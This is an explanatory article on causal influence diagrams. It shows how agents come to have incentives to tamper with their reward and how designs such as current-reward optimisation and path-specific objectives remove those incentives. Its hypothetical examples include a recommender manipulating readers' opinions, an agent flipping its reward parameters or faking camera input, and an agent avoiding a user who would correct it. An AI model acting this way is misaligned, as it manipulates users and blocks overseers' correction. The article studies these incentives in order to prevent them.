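# Reward Tampering and Path-Specific Objectives in Causal Influence Diagrams

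## How can a causal diagram show what an agent has an incentive to control?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. Its designers pick the reward to stand for some task, but the agent can sometimes get more reward by interfering with whatever produces it than by doing the task. Recommender systems are the usual example. A platform wants to show people posts that interest them, so it rewards its recommender system for every click. But posts also change what users think and feel, which affects what they click. A capable enough system could therefore raise its reward by making users angrier, or narrower in their interests, and so easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that social media algorithms already do something like this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt,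 Hutter and colleagues, 2021) points out that, if he is right, present-day systems already tamper with the process that produces their reward.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of such a situation. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and separate kinds of node mark the agent's decisions and the quantities it maximises. Most of the theory comes from a small group of researchers, many of them at DeepMind and Oxford, who wanted to spot bad incentives before anyone trains the agent. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter released the tampering paper as a preprint in 2019, and Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for the 2021 revision. The general definitions come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which merges two preprints from 2019 and 2020. Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors added path-specific objectives in 2022. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives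 and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extended the definitions and reworked the recommender example.

### From causal models to influence diagrams

Correlations alone cannot show whether an agent gains by changing opinions, because that is a question about cause and effect. Carey illustrates the difference with a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer with 90% confidence that the sprinkler is on, but someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 50%. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed the framework behind all this work, $P(S=1 \mid H=1) = 0.9$ but $P(S=1 \mid do(H=1)) = 0.5$.

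Pearl's structural causal models have four ingredients:

- the variables of interest;
- a random input for each variable, standing for everything the model leaves out;
- a probability distribution over those inputs;
- a function for each variable, which computes its value from its parents in the graph and its own random input.

The random inputs $\varepsilon$ determine the values of all the other variables. An intervention $do(X=x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. The potential response $Y_x(\varepsilon)$ is the value of $Y$ under this intervention, given the inputs $\varepsilon$.

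The definition of an incentive relies on nested potential responses. Let $D$ be the posts a recommender shows, $O$ the reader's opinions and $U$ the number of clicks. Then $O_d$ denotes the opinions the reader would have had after seeing some other posts $d$, and $U_{O_d}$ denotes the number of clicks the system would get if the reader held those opinions but the system showed its actual posts. The alternative posts therefore affect clicks only through the reader's opinions. Formally, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$.

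No experiment can create this situation directly, because nobody can read one set of posts while holding the opinions that another set would have produced. Such counterfactuals are also why the theory needs functions and not just probabilities. In one imaginary town, 10% of lawns thrive when dry and die when watered, while the rest need water. In a second town, 10% of lawns always thrive, 10% never do and 80% need water. Watering every lawn gives 90% healthy grass in both towns, and watering none gives 10%. But of the lawns that are healthy when watered, none in the first town would have been healthy without water, while one in nine in the second would have been.

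Influence diagrams, long used in decision analysis, sort a problem's variables into decisions, utilities and everything else. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows must also follow the direction of cause and effect. Arrows into a decision, called information links, show what the agent can observe when it decides. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. A structural causal influence model adds a random input for every variable and a function for every variable except the decisions. The agent provides the missing function, its policy $\pi$, which turns observations into a decision and can use the decision's random input to randomise. Once the policy is fixed, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, where interventions and potential responses have their usual meaning. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities.

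### When control of a variable pays

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with the nested potential response. Take a single decision $D$ and a decision context $pa$, meaning a set of observations that the agent has a positive probability of facing. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in that context if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa]$$

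for some alternative decision $d$. In words, expected utility changes when $X$ alone takes the value it would have had under another decision, while the agent's actual decision goes on affecting everything else. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, offer a helpful way to picture this. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that touches the world only through $X$ and one that acts through every other route. If the copy that works through $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive exists.

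The graphical criterion can be checked from the diagram alone, without the full model of functions and probabilities needed to check the definition directly. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility that passes through $X$ (or ends there, since $X$ may itself be the utility). A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it.

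The proof has two halves. First, suppose no such path exists. Then there is either no directed path from the decision to $X$, so $X_d = X$ for every setting of the random inputs, or no directed path from $X$ to the utility, so changing $X$ doesn't affect $U$. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$, so the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive. This argument doesn't depend on the functions, so it holds for every model with that diagram.

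For the other half, suppose the path exists. We only need to build one model where the incentive appears. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each variable on the path copy the one before it, and fix everything off the path at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which earns 1. If $X$ is reset to the value it would have had under decision 0, that 0 is copied along the path to the utility, and expected utility falls from 1 to 0.

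A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path only makes the incentive possible, because a function can ignore one of its inputs. For example, readers might click on the same posts whatever their opinions. Opinions would then have no effect on clicks, despite the arrow between them. In their analysis of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, but not that it has one. This is useful to a designer who wants assurance that a bad incentive is absent, provided that the diagram includes every real causal link.

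Earlier work on these diagrams used a broader notion, the "intervention incentive", which decision analysts know as value of control. $X$ has value of control if being able to set it freely would benefit the agent. This notion is far too broad because it includes variables that the agent's decision cannot affect. A chess program would benefit from making its opponent resign, for example, even if none of its moves could bring that about. Similarly, the opinions a reader held before opening the site and the platform's model of those opinions both affect clicks, so both have value of control, but the recommender's choice of posts can't change either one. Requiring a path from the decision to $X$, as well as from $X$ to the utility, removes these cases. The definition also excludes side effects, meaning influence on $X$ that does not contribute to utility.

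### Response incentives and fairness

A designer also needs to know which variables will affect the agent's decision. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention on $X$ changes the decision for at least one setting of the random inputs, that is, $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Designers want a response incentive on a shutdown button, but not on a job applicant's gender.

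A directed path from $X$ to the decision is necessary here but not sufficient, because an optimal agent can ignore an observation that tells it nothing useful. A rule called d-separation identifies such observations. Given a set of known variables, a path between two others carries no information in either of these cases:

- it passes through a known variable that is a link in a chain or the common cause at a fork;
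- it passes through a variable where two arrows meet head to head, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is known.

An observation is nonrequisite if all its paths to the utilities that the decision can affect are closed in this sense, given the decision and the other observations. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from $X$ to the decision remains after the information links from all nonrequisite observations are deleted.

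The proof again combines a general argument with a constructed example. In any model, some optimal policy ignores all the nonrequisite observations. If no path remains after the deletion, changing $X$ cannot affect that policy's decision. For the converse, let $Z$ be a fair coin worth $+1$ or $-1$, and let the utility be $D \cdot Z$, so that the agent wants to match the coin. The agent sees only $W = X \cdot Z$. Normally $X$ is 1, so copying $W$ always gives a utility of 1. If $X$ is set to 0, $W$ is always 0, so the agent has to guess and gets an average utility of 0. The intervention on $X$ must therefore have changed the decision.

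Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair towards an attribute, such as race, exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. Under a standard definition by Matt Kusner and co-authors, a decision rule is counterfactually fair towards an attribute if the decision would have had the same probabilities had the person's attribute been different, given everything known about that person. An auditor can therefore check whether a training set-up pushes towards unfair models without testing each model it produces.

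In a hypothetical example, a program predicts a driver's accident risk from marital status and home address, and is scored on how well its predictions match recorded accidents. In this example, age affects how often people crash, race affects where they live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Marital status affects none of these things.

Age has no directed path to the prediction, so no version of the program can respond to it. The program does see marital status, and a badly trained version might use it. But marital status adds no information about the records once the address and the prediction are known, so its link to the prediction is removed and an optimal program can ignore it. The path from race through address to the prediction remains, because address helps to predict the records. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race,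 even though the program never sees anyone's race and race, by assumption, doesn't affect how people drive. Kusner's graphical test checks only whether an attribute is upstream of the decision, so it would have flagged marital status as well.

Withholding the address from the program removes the incentive but makes it somewhat less accurate. *Agent Incentives* applies the same remedy to a university that predicts applicants' grades, where withholding the name of the high school removes the response incentive on race. But once the high school is hidden, race itself becomes useful information, and the program would exploit any new input that correlated with it. A prior question is whether influence through an address or a school is unfair at all, and answering it requires distinguishing between causal paths.

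### The click example in numbers

Suppose the recommender chooses a sequence of five posts, and the reader sees the link to each one only after clicking the one before. The definitions above cover one decision, so treat the choice of the whole sequence as that decision. Readers click on a cat post with probability 0.5, whatever came earlier. Five cat posts therefore bring

$$0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 \approx 0.97$$

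clicks on average. Pandas start out less popular, and readers click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4. Anyone who does click, however, becomes an enthusiast and follows every panda link after that. Five panda posts bring $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$ clicks.

A system that maximises clicks will show the pandas, and their advantage grows with the length of the session. With one link, cats get more clicks on average, but with two, pandas average 0.80 clicks and cats 0.75. Each further panda post adds 0.4 clicks, while an all-cat sequence can never average more than one click in total.

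The definition of a control incentive can be checked on these figures. The optimal decision is pandas, which earns 2.0. Let the alternative $d$ be cats, which leave opinions about pandas unchanged. Keep showing pandas, but hold the reader's opinions where cats would have left them. The reader now clicks each panda post with probability 0.4, and the expected total is

$$0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 \approx 0.66.$$

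Since 0.66 differs from 2.0, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions. The path through opinions showed only that this incentive was possible.

One existing test of whether the system *intends* to change those opinions, from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, is whether it would be content with another policy if the opinions changed anyway. If the reader were certain to become a panda enthusiast, cat posts would still earn only 0.97 (assuming that a taste for pandas doesn't affect the taste for cats). The system would keep showing pandas, so by this test the change of opinion is not, on its own, what it intends. Under a second test, which Carey adds, an agent intends an effect if removing it would make the agent's best policy no better than the alternative. Pandas without the change of opinion earn 0.66, less than cats, so by this test the system does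 intend the change. Carey proves that both tests share the graphical criterion of the control incentive, and notes that the second is closer to it in form. The tests disagree in this example, and Carey's seems to match people's worries about recommenders better.

The designers can fix this by rewarding the system for the clicks that the reader would have given with their original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Cats still score 0.97, but pandas now score 0.66, so the system picks cats. The change removes the diagram's arrow from influenced opinions to the utility, so no path runs from the posts through those opinions to the reward. The system still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, which the designers want because it has to find posts that readers like. The platform loses about half its clicks as a result.

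The prediction now has to describe the reader as they were before the session, which ordinary click logs don't do. In panda sessions, readers see 2.6 links on average and click on 2.0 of them. A predictor fitted to the logs would therefore estimate the appeal of a panda post at about 77%, well above that of a cat post, and the system would go back to pandas. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own. This recovers the correct 40%, but requires discarding every click after the first.

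Carey's version of the objective is based instead on what the reader would have clicked on after seeing "inert" posts, which leave preferences unchanged. Nobody can observe those hypothetical clicks either. Carey cites 2022 work by Carroll and co-authors, which gives one set of assumptions under which a platform could infer these clicks by estimating a user's hidden opinions from gradual changes in behaviour over long periods of use.

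## Which agent designs remove the incentive to tamper with reward?

The recommender in the click example raised its reward by changing its users. An agent could also change how its reward is computed. Everitt and colleagues call the system that computes it the reward process. It consists of the reward function that the designers implemented, the inputs that function receives and the way users update it. The observed reward is the number this process sends to the agent, while the intended reward is the number that would encourage the task the designers want done.

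In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, an agent scored more by going round in a small circle, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, than by trying to win the race. This is reward gaming, because the agent exploited a badly specified reward without changing the reward process. An agent that tampers with reward changes the process itself. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and an agent that found it could in principle rewrite its own score.

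Reward function tampering is improper influence on the implemented reward function or on the feedback that trains it. For example, a robot trained by a user pressing a button on its head might find that it can press the button by banging its head against a wall. Reward-input tampering leaves the function intact but falsifies the information it receives about the world, as when a robot glues a picture in front of its own camera. The remedies differ because designers usually know exactly how a program turns its inputs into a reward but can't write down how the world produces a camera image.

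### Rocks, diamonds and two reward parameters

Everitt and colleagues test their designs on a small imaginary world. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. Two numbers stored in the grid, the reward parameters, fix what each object is worth, so at every step the agent observes

$$R = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

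The intended reward parameters are $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but each flips sign when the agent steps on its square. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$, but an agent that has set both parameters to $+1$ observes a reward of 3.

Let $A_1$ be the agent's first action, $S_2$ the positions of the agent and the objects after that action, $\Theta_2$ the reward parameters after it, and $R_2$ the reward. The designers want the agent to earn its reward by moving diamonds, which is the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent can also tamper with the parameters, which is the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. Because this second path exists, the criterion for control incentives implies that a standard agent may have an incentive to control its reward parameters, and in this grid it does.

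### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most defences, such as locking away or encrypting the reward parameters, so they change what the agent optimises. A standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of $\sum_k R(S_k; \Theta_k)$, which scores each future state by the parameters in force when the agent reaches it. An agent that optimises its current reward function chooses, at time $t$, the plan with the highest expected value of $\sum_k R(S_k; \Theta_t)$, which scores every future state by the parameters in force at time $t$. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for his "Gödel machines", programs able to rewrite any part of their own code.

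The arrow from $\Theta_2$ to the first agent's reward has been removed. That agent would still get more reward if $\Theta_1$ assigned higher rewards, but $\Theta_1$ is already fixed when the agent acts. In the gridworld, the agent scores the plan of flipping the rock parameter and bringing in two rocks and a diamond at $-1$, and the plan of bringing in only the diamond at $+1$.

This design requires query access, which means the agent can look up the reward of a state without visiting it. This is often feasible because the reward function is usually a computer program, though the program and the agent must describe states in compatible terms. A reward model learned from experience cannot replace query access. If the agent accidentally flips the rock parameter a few times, an accurate model will predict that flipping it raises the reward, and the agent will prefer plans that include the flip.

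Changing the reward parameters still changes what the agent does next. If the parameters reward both rocks and diamonds up to some step, and only diamonds after that, the agent will carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent. The design has two forms, which differ in whether the agent takes its future change of objective into account.

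The difference matters most when the designers have made a mistake. Suppose the parameters start as $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds, and a user stands on the short route to the rocks, ready to correct the parameters. The agent has time to bring in two rocks by the short route, but only one by a detour. After a correction, it would bring in one diamond instead of rocks.

The agent that plans for its change of objective (Everitt and colleagues call it "TI-considering") works backwards from the last step, asking at each one what its later self will do with whatever parameters it then has. It values the detour at 1. On the short route, it foresees the correction and the diamond, which its current parameters value at $-1$. So it avoids the user and gathers a rock. In the diagram, its incentive runs along the path

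$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The parameters no longer affect the first agent's reward directly, but they determine what its later self tries to do, which affects the states the first agent cares about. Such an agent will protect its reward function from accidents, attackers, and its own designers.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if all its later actions would serve its current reward parameters. It takes the short route because it expects to gather two rocks that way and only one by the detour. The user corrects the parameters on the way, and the agent goes to gather a diamond instead. It doesn't seek out the correction, but it has no reason to avoid it.

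This second agent has a false belief about its own future, so Everitt and colleagues draw one diagram of reality and another of what the agent believes. In the believed diagram, the later action $A_2$ is chosen to maximize reward under $\Theta_1$, so observing $\Theta_2$ doesn't help the agent choose it. The information link from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ is therefore nonrequisite, and deleting it leaves no path from the earlier action through $\Theta_2$ to the reward.

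Training has to preserve this false belief, and the 2019 version of the paper warns that some common learning algorithms could undo it. SARSA estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, so it may learn to anticipate corrections to the agent. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take whichever action currently looks best, so it may naturally ignore such corrections.

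The argument needs three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's behaviour. This fails where other parties can read the agent's code. Game theorists have studied programs that inspect each other before making a deal, and there an agent may need to change its reward function to get a good contract.
- It is state-based, so it scores rocks and diamonds and not the parameters themselves. If the current function also paid a point for every parameter set to $+1$, flipping the rock parameter would again raise the agent's score.
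- It is uninformative, so a later reward function tells the agent nothing useful about the rest of the world. Imagine a user who changes the rock parameter whenever a passage in the grid is blocked. The new setting would show which routes are open, and an agent still bent on gathering rocks would have a reason to influence the parameter so that it could read it.

Even when all three hold, the TI-ignoring agent tolerates correction but does nothing to keep it possible. If the shortest way to a diamond crosses the parameter squares, it will walk over them and reverse its own objective. It also won't repair a broken channel through which users correct it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a worse case, where an agent rewarded for diamonds can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent can predict that its user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function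 at that point. It starts the process anyway, because its current function gives reward for every diamond. Designers could penalise such actions in the reward function, but they would have to anticipate them.

### Learning the intended reward

Many systems learn their reward function from users' feedback, so an agent can tamper by choosing whose feedback to hear. The 2019 version adds two characters to the grid: an expert, who truthfully says what the designers want, and a fool. In a worked example, the expert has already told the agent to collect diamonds, and the fool always answers "rock". The agent has two actions left. Trying to collect a diamond works a quarter of the time, and trying to collect a rock always works. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it collects an object that matches the latest feedback.

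Two attempts at a diamond are worth $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Asking the fool earns nothing on the first action, but the rock then earns 1 on the second, so a standard agent asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent evaluates the rock using its current feedback, so it values this plan at 0 and tries for diamonds instead. But before it has any feedback, it has no reason to look for the expert or the fool, and may wander until it meets one of them by chance.

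Direct learning changes the agent's reward to $R(S_k; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ stands for the intended reward parameters. The agent never observes these parameters, and may finish its task without knowing how much reward it earned. It starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\Theta_*$ and updates it by Bayes' rule as feedback arrives. The direct path from feedback to reward disappears, because feedback is now only evidence about parameters that were already fixed. In the grid, the agent consults the expert and gathers what the expert recommends. It knows that the fool would say "rock" in any case, so it learns nothing from the fool's answer.

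An agent of this kind can't plan to push its beliefs in a convenient direction. Whatever policy $\pi$ it follows, the average of its possible later beliefs equals its present belief:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid \text{states, feedback}) \mid \pi\right] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

The equation is only guaranteed to hold under the agent's own model. The designers have to specify how likely each piece of feedback is for every possible $\Theta_*$ and every state, including states in which the agent has manipulated someone. The agent can't learn this from its data, because it never sees $\Theta_*$. If the designers wrongly describe the fool as reliable, an agent that starts out undecided will expect an even chance of hearing "diamond" and have no preference between the answers. It will then hear "rock" every time and believe it. In some circumstances, corrupted feedback makes the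 users' true preferences impossible to identify from any amount of data.

The other learning design uses counterfactual reward functions. The designers name a safe policy, and the agent tries to maximise the reward function that users would have given it if it had followed that policy. To evaluate a plan, the agent:

1. predicts the states and reward functions that would result from the plan;
2. uses them to infer what the users intend;
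3. works out which reward functions the same users would have implemented under the safe policy;
4. scores the predicted states by those reward functions.

The agent's real actions don't affect what would have happened under the safe policy, so the path from action through the reward function to reward disappears. In the worked example, as long as the safe policy doesn't visit the fool, asking the fool scores 0 and the agent tries for diamonds.

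A safe policy serves only to elicit feedback, so it does not need to be good at gathering diamonds. But it must elicit some, because standing in a corner might be safe and still leave all the original mistakes in the reward function. The agent also needs a causal model accurate enough to predict how users would have reacted to events that never happened, and such a model is harder to test than an ordinary forecast.

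Both designs leave the agent with a reason to influence the feedback it learns from, because better information about the users' intentions leads to better actions later, and so to more reward. The path runs from the action to the feedback, then to the agent's next action, and on through the state to the reward. The d-separation test does not delete the link from the feedback to the next action, because the feedback is informative.

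This resembles the path that made the TI-considering agent avoid its user, but in that case the later action served a different objective, which the agent wanted to keep from taking over. Here both actions serve the same objective, so the agent gains only by making the feedback more informative. This is often welcome, since the agent will ask the expert and may repair a broken feedback channel, but it might also interrogate its user. If the agent already knew how much the user would dislike being interrogated, it would count that against the plan, but it is still trying to learn the user's preferences.

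### When the agent can fake what the reward function sees

So far the reward function has had access to the true positions of the rocks and diamonds, but a real robot's reward function has to rely on something like a camera. Suppose a trip to fetch a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while a photograph of a diamond placed in front of the lens always registers as a diamond. If reward depends on the current image, the photograph yields an expected reward of 1 and the trip 0.25. Optimising the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive to use the photograph, because that function already rewards it.

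The same trick would work in principle for the camera. The agent would score plans by how the camera works now, not by how it will work after the agent has interfered. However, the designers would have to tell the agent exactly how states of the world become images, a relation that is usually too complex to write down and not under their control.

One remedy is a history-based reward, which depends on all the agent's past observations and actions. Because the history includes the step where the agent picked up the photograph, the reward function can give no reward for what the camera shows afterwards. But the designers must write a function that detects every kind of fakery from a long record of images and movements, and the incentive to tamper returns if the function misses any.

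With belief-based rewards, the reward function scores the agent's own estimate of the state of the world, which the agent updates from its observations and actions. After the agent puts up a photograph, its estimate is still that the goal area is empty, so the photograph is worth 0 and the trip 0.25.

The camera still affects the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs affect the reward, so the protection here comes from probability rather than a missing path. If the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities, then by the agent's own model its expected reward depends only on the expected state of the world, and faking observations can't raise it. Other ways of scoring beliefs can reintroduce the problem. For example, if the function gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent thinks a diamond is at least 50% likely,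 an agent that thinks it exactly 50% likely would get 1 by not looking, but only 0.5 on average by checking.

The agent must also judge future beliefs with its present predictive model. Otherwise it could gain by altering the model so that it would later believe there were more diamonds. The designers also have to find the agent's concept of diamonds and attach the reward to that. If they attached it to the agent's belief about images of diamonds, the agent would again have an incentive to fake the images. In practice, when one component searches for plans and another predicts their results, the search may find plans that score well only because the predictions are wrong. Everitt and colleagues consider this a milder danger, since plans based on false predictions usually fail.

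### Combining the designs

The remedies fit together because they change different parts of the objective. One choice concerns which reward function the agent uses, another what that function takes as input, and a third whether the agent plans for its own correction. A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards picks the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_k R(B_k; \Theta_t),$$

where $B_k$ is its belief at time $k$, computed with its present predictive model. It has no incentive to flip the parameters, avoid the user or hold up a photograph. The 2019 version also suggests running several designs side by side and letting each veto the others' plans, because their weaknesses differ.

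All of these designs assume that the agent acts in fixed, objective time steps. If the agent could alter the clock, it might collect more reward by fitting extra steps into periods when reward is high, and none of the changes to the reward function would prevent that.

Everitt and colleagues support their nine claims about these agents by reasoning about the diagrams, and report no experiments. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter had earlier described a small test in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post that accompanied the paper's 2019 version. The test borrowed a rule from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where players push words around to change the rules. The agent could push the word "reward" so that it was rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds, and there were more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to do this and observed more reward. The agent that optimised its current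 reward function did not push the word and was much better at collecting diamonds.

That agent had two learned predictors, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds, and followed whichever the current rule favoured. Its designers had already separated the quantities that mattered, which is easy in a gridworld and much harder elsewhere. People are supposed to push the words when they play *Baba Is You*, so the move counts as tampering here only because the designers wanted diamonds. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has since turned the idea of optimising the current objective into a practical learning method, and applies it to problems beyond tampering with rewards or sensors.

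How to specify a good reward remains an open problem. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a lift. If the designers penalise only the time people spend waiting, the lift hurries to pick them up and never lets them out. If they penalise travel time too, it neglects the upper floors when the building is busy. Penalising the square of each person's total time produces sensible service. A lift that optimised its current reward function would have no incentive to rewrite the first of these rules, and would keep its passengers inside until someone else rewrote it.

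## How does a path-specific objective ignore one route to reward?

The designs against reward tampering protect a reward function, which its designers can hope to get right eventually, but nobody can specify the right political opinions for the readers of a news feed. Designers might still want a recommender to learn what its readers like and notice when their views change, without changing those views to get clicks. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a general way to train such an agent.

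"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the environment delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it. Political opinions are subtle because there may be no defensible ranking of them, or because it would be wrong to build one into a machine. The program that computes an agent's reward is subtle because a penalty for rewriting it may stop working once the agent has rewritten it. A reward for a share's price is easy to specify, but the law may forbid anyone to move the price on purpose.

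Leaving the delicate variable out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. The recommender in the click example earned its reward from clicks alone, and it still had an incentive to change opinions because opinions affect clicks. Farquhar and colleagues draw the general case by splitting the state at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$, which covers everything else. Even if the reward depends only on the robust part, the diagram contains the path

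$$A_0 \to Z_1 \to S_2 \to R_2,$$

so it admits a control incentive on $Z_1$. Paying the agent to keep $Z$ constant would only add another path from $Z$ to the reward. A recommender with that objective would have a reason to stop its readers from changing their minds.

### The effect along chosen edges

Judea Pearl worked out how to measure influence along some causal routes and not others in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of his examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. To find out, the manufacturer needs to switch off the route from the drug to the headache and leave everything else in place. A trial that gave every patient the same dose of aspirin wouldn't do this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons.

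Pearl's method compares a new value of the cause with a default value:

1. Select the edges of the graph that will carry the new value.
2. Work out what every variable would be under the default value.
3. Work through the graph again with the new value, keeping the random inputs the same. Each selected edge passes on the newly calculated value, and every other edge passes on the value from step 2.
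4. Subtract the outcome under the default from the new outcome.

Suppose an action $a$ has two consequences, $s = a$ and $z = 2a$, and the utility is $u = s + z$. Under the default action $a = 0$, $s$, $z$ and $u$ are all 0. Setting $a = 1$ gives $s = 1$, $z = 2$ and $u = 3$, so the total effect is 3. To find the effect through $s$ alone, we compute $s$ with $a = 1$ but $z$ with the default $a = 0$. This gives $s = 1$, $z = 0$ and $u = 1$, so the effect is 1.

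The effect along the other route is 2, and the two effects add up to the total because these equations are linear. If the utility were $s \cdot z$ instead, the total effect would be 2 but the effect along either route alone would be 0, because the product is 0 unless both $s$ and $z$ are nonzero.

The method switches edges rather than whole variables because a single variable can lie on both kinds of route. Suppose $z = x$, $w = z + x$ and $y = z + w$, and we want only the effect of $x$ on $y$ along $x \to z \to w \to y$. Again let $x$ change from 0 to 1. Then $w$ receives the new $z$ but the old $x$, so $w = 1$, and $y$ receives the new $w$ but the old $z$, so $y = 1$. If every edge carried the change, $y$ would be 3. Here $z$ passes 1 to $w$ but 0 to $y$, which never happens in a real run of the system.

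### From an effect to an objective

A path-specific objective counts only the path-specific effect of an action on return. Designers have to choose the edges $G'$ that count and a default action $\bar a$. They also need a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, because the return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The agent then scores each action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a; \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon),$$

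where $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's effect along $G'$, $\mathcal{U}$ is the total return and $\varepsilon$ stands for the random inputs.

To protect a delicate state, the designers leave out every arrow into it from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state have to go too, because an action could otherwise reach $Z_2$ by way of $S_1$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this reduced graph admits no control incentive on the delicate state, and that the objective is equal, up to a constant, to

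$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon).$$

This is the return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$, with the delicate state held to the values it would have had under the default action. The proof follows Pearl's steps. No selected edge carries the new action to $Z$, so everything that depends on $Z$ receives $Z$'s default values, and the rest of the calculation proceeds as usual. The constant is the expected return under the default action, which is the same for every candidate action and so doesn't affect the agent's choice.

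Everitt and colleagues had already pointed out that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect on utility that goes through a given variable. Under the new objective, that effect is zero for the delicate state. But the arrows out of $Z$ remain, so the agent can still see the delicate state and adapt to it.

### Barging

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes too long and earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, so taking it achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the path. A standard agent pushes the person, takes the short route and earns 10.

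The person's position is the delicate state. A path-specific objective holds it at "path" when calculating the return, whatever the agent does. Barging and then taking the short way now scores 0, because the person is still in the way in this calculation. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. At each decision it holds the person's position at its current value, which is now "river", and the short way then scores 10. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent adapts to events it did not cause on purpose. But the objective would also give the agent no credit for pulling the person out, because it ignores all effects on the person's position, good or bad.

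Another version tested takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by mistake. The results were judged by a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. Designers could use that penalty in this small world, but the method is meant for cases where they can't say what to penalise.

| Agent | Expected return | Return with position held | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | n.a. | −1 |
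| Path-specific, no errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agents get a low expected return, as they should, because that return includes the reward for barging. Outside a toy world, the safety of such an agent also depends on the delicate state being stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence the state is unlikely to harm it.

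### Choosing the default

In the barging world, it's obvious where the person would be if the agent left them alone. But designers usually have to forecast the delicate state, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline.

| Baseline | Values used for the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would follow from a trusted default policy | A good enough simulation of the whole system |
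| State baseline | Those predicted by a rule for how the state normally changes | Knowledge of its natural course |
| Fixed state | Its value when the agent decides, or at the start | A record of that value, and little change over time |

For a recommender, a policy baseline could simulate how readers' tastes would develop if they saw randomly chosen topics. A state baseline could assume that each reader's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. A fixed state would use readers' initial tastes. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics.

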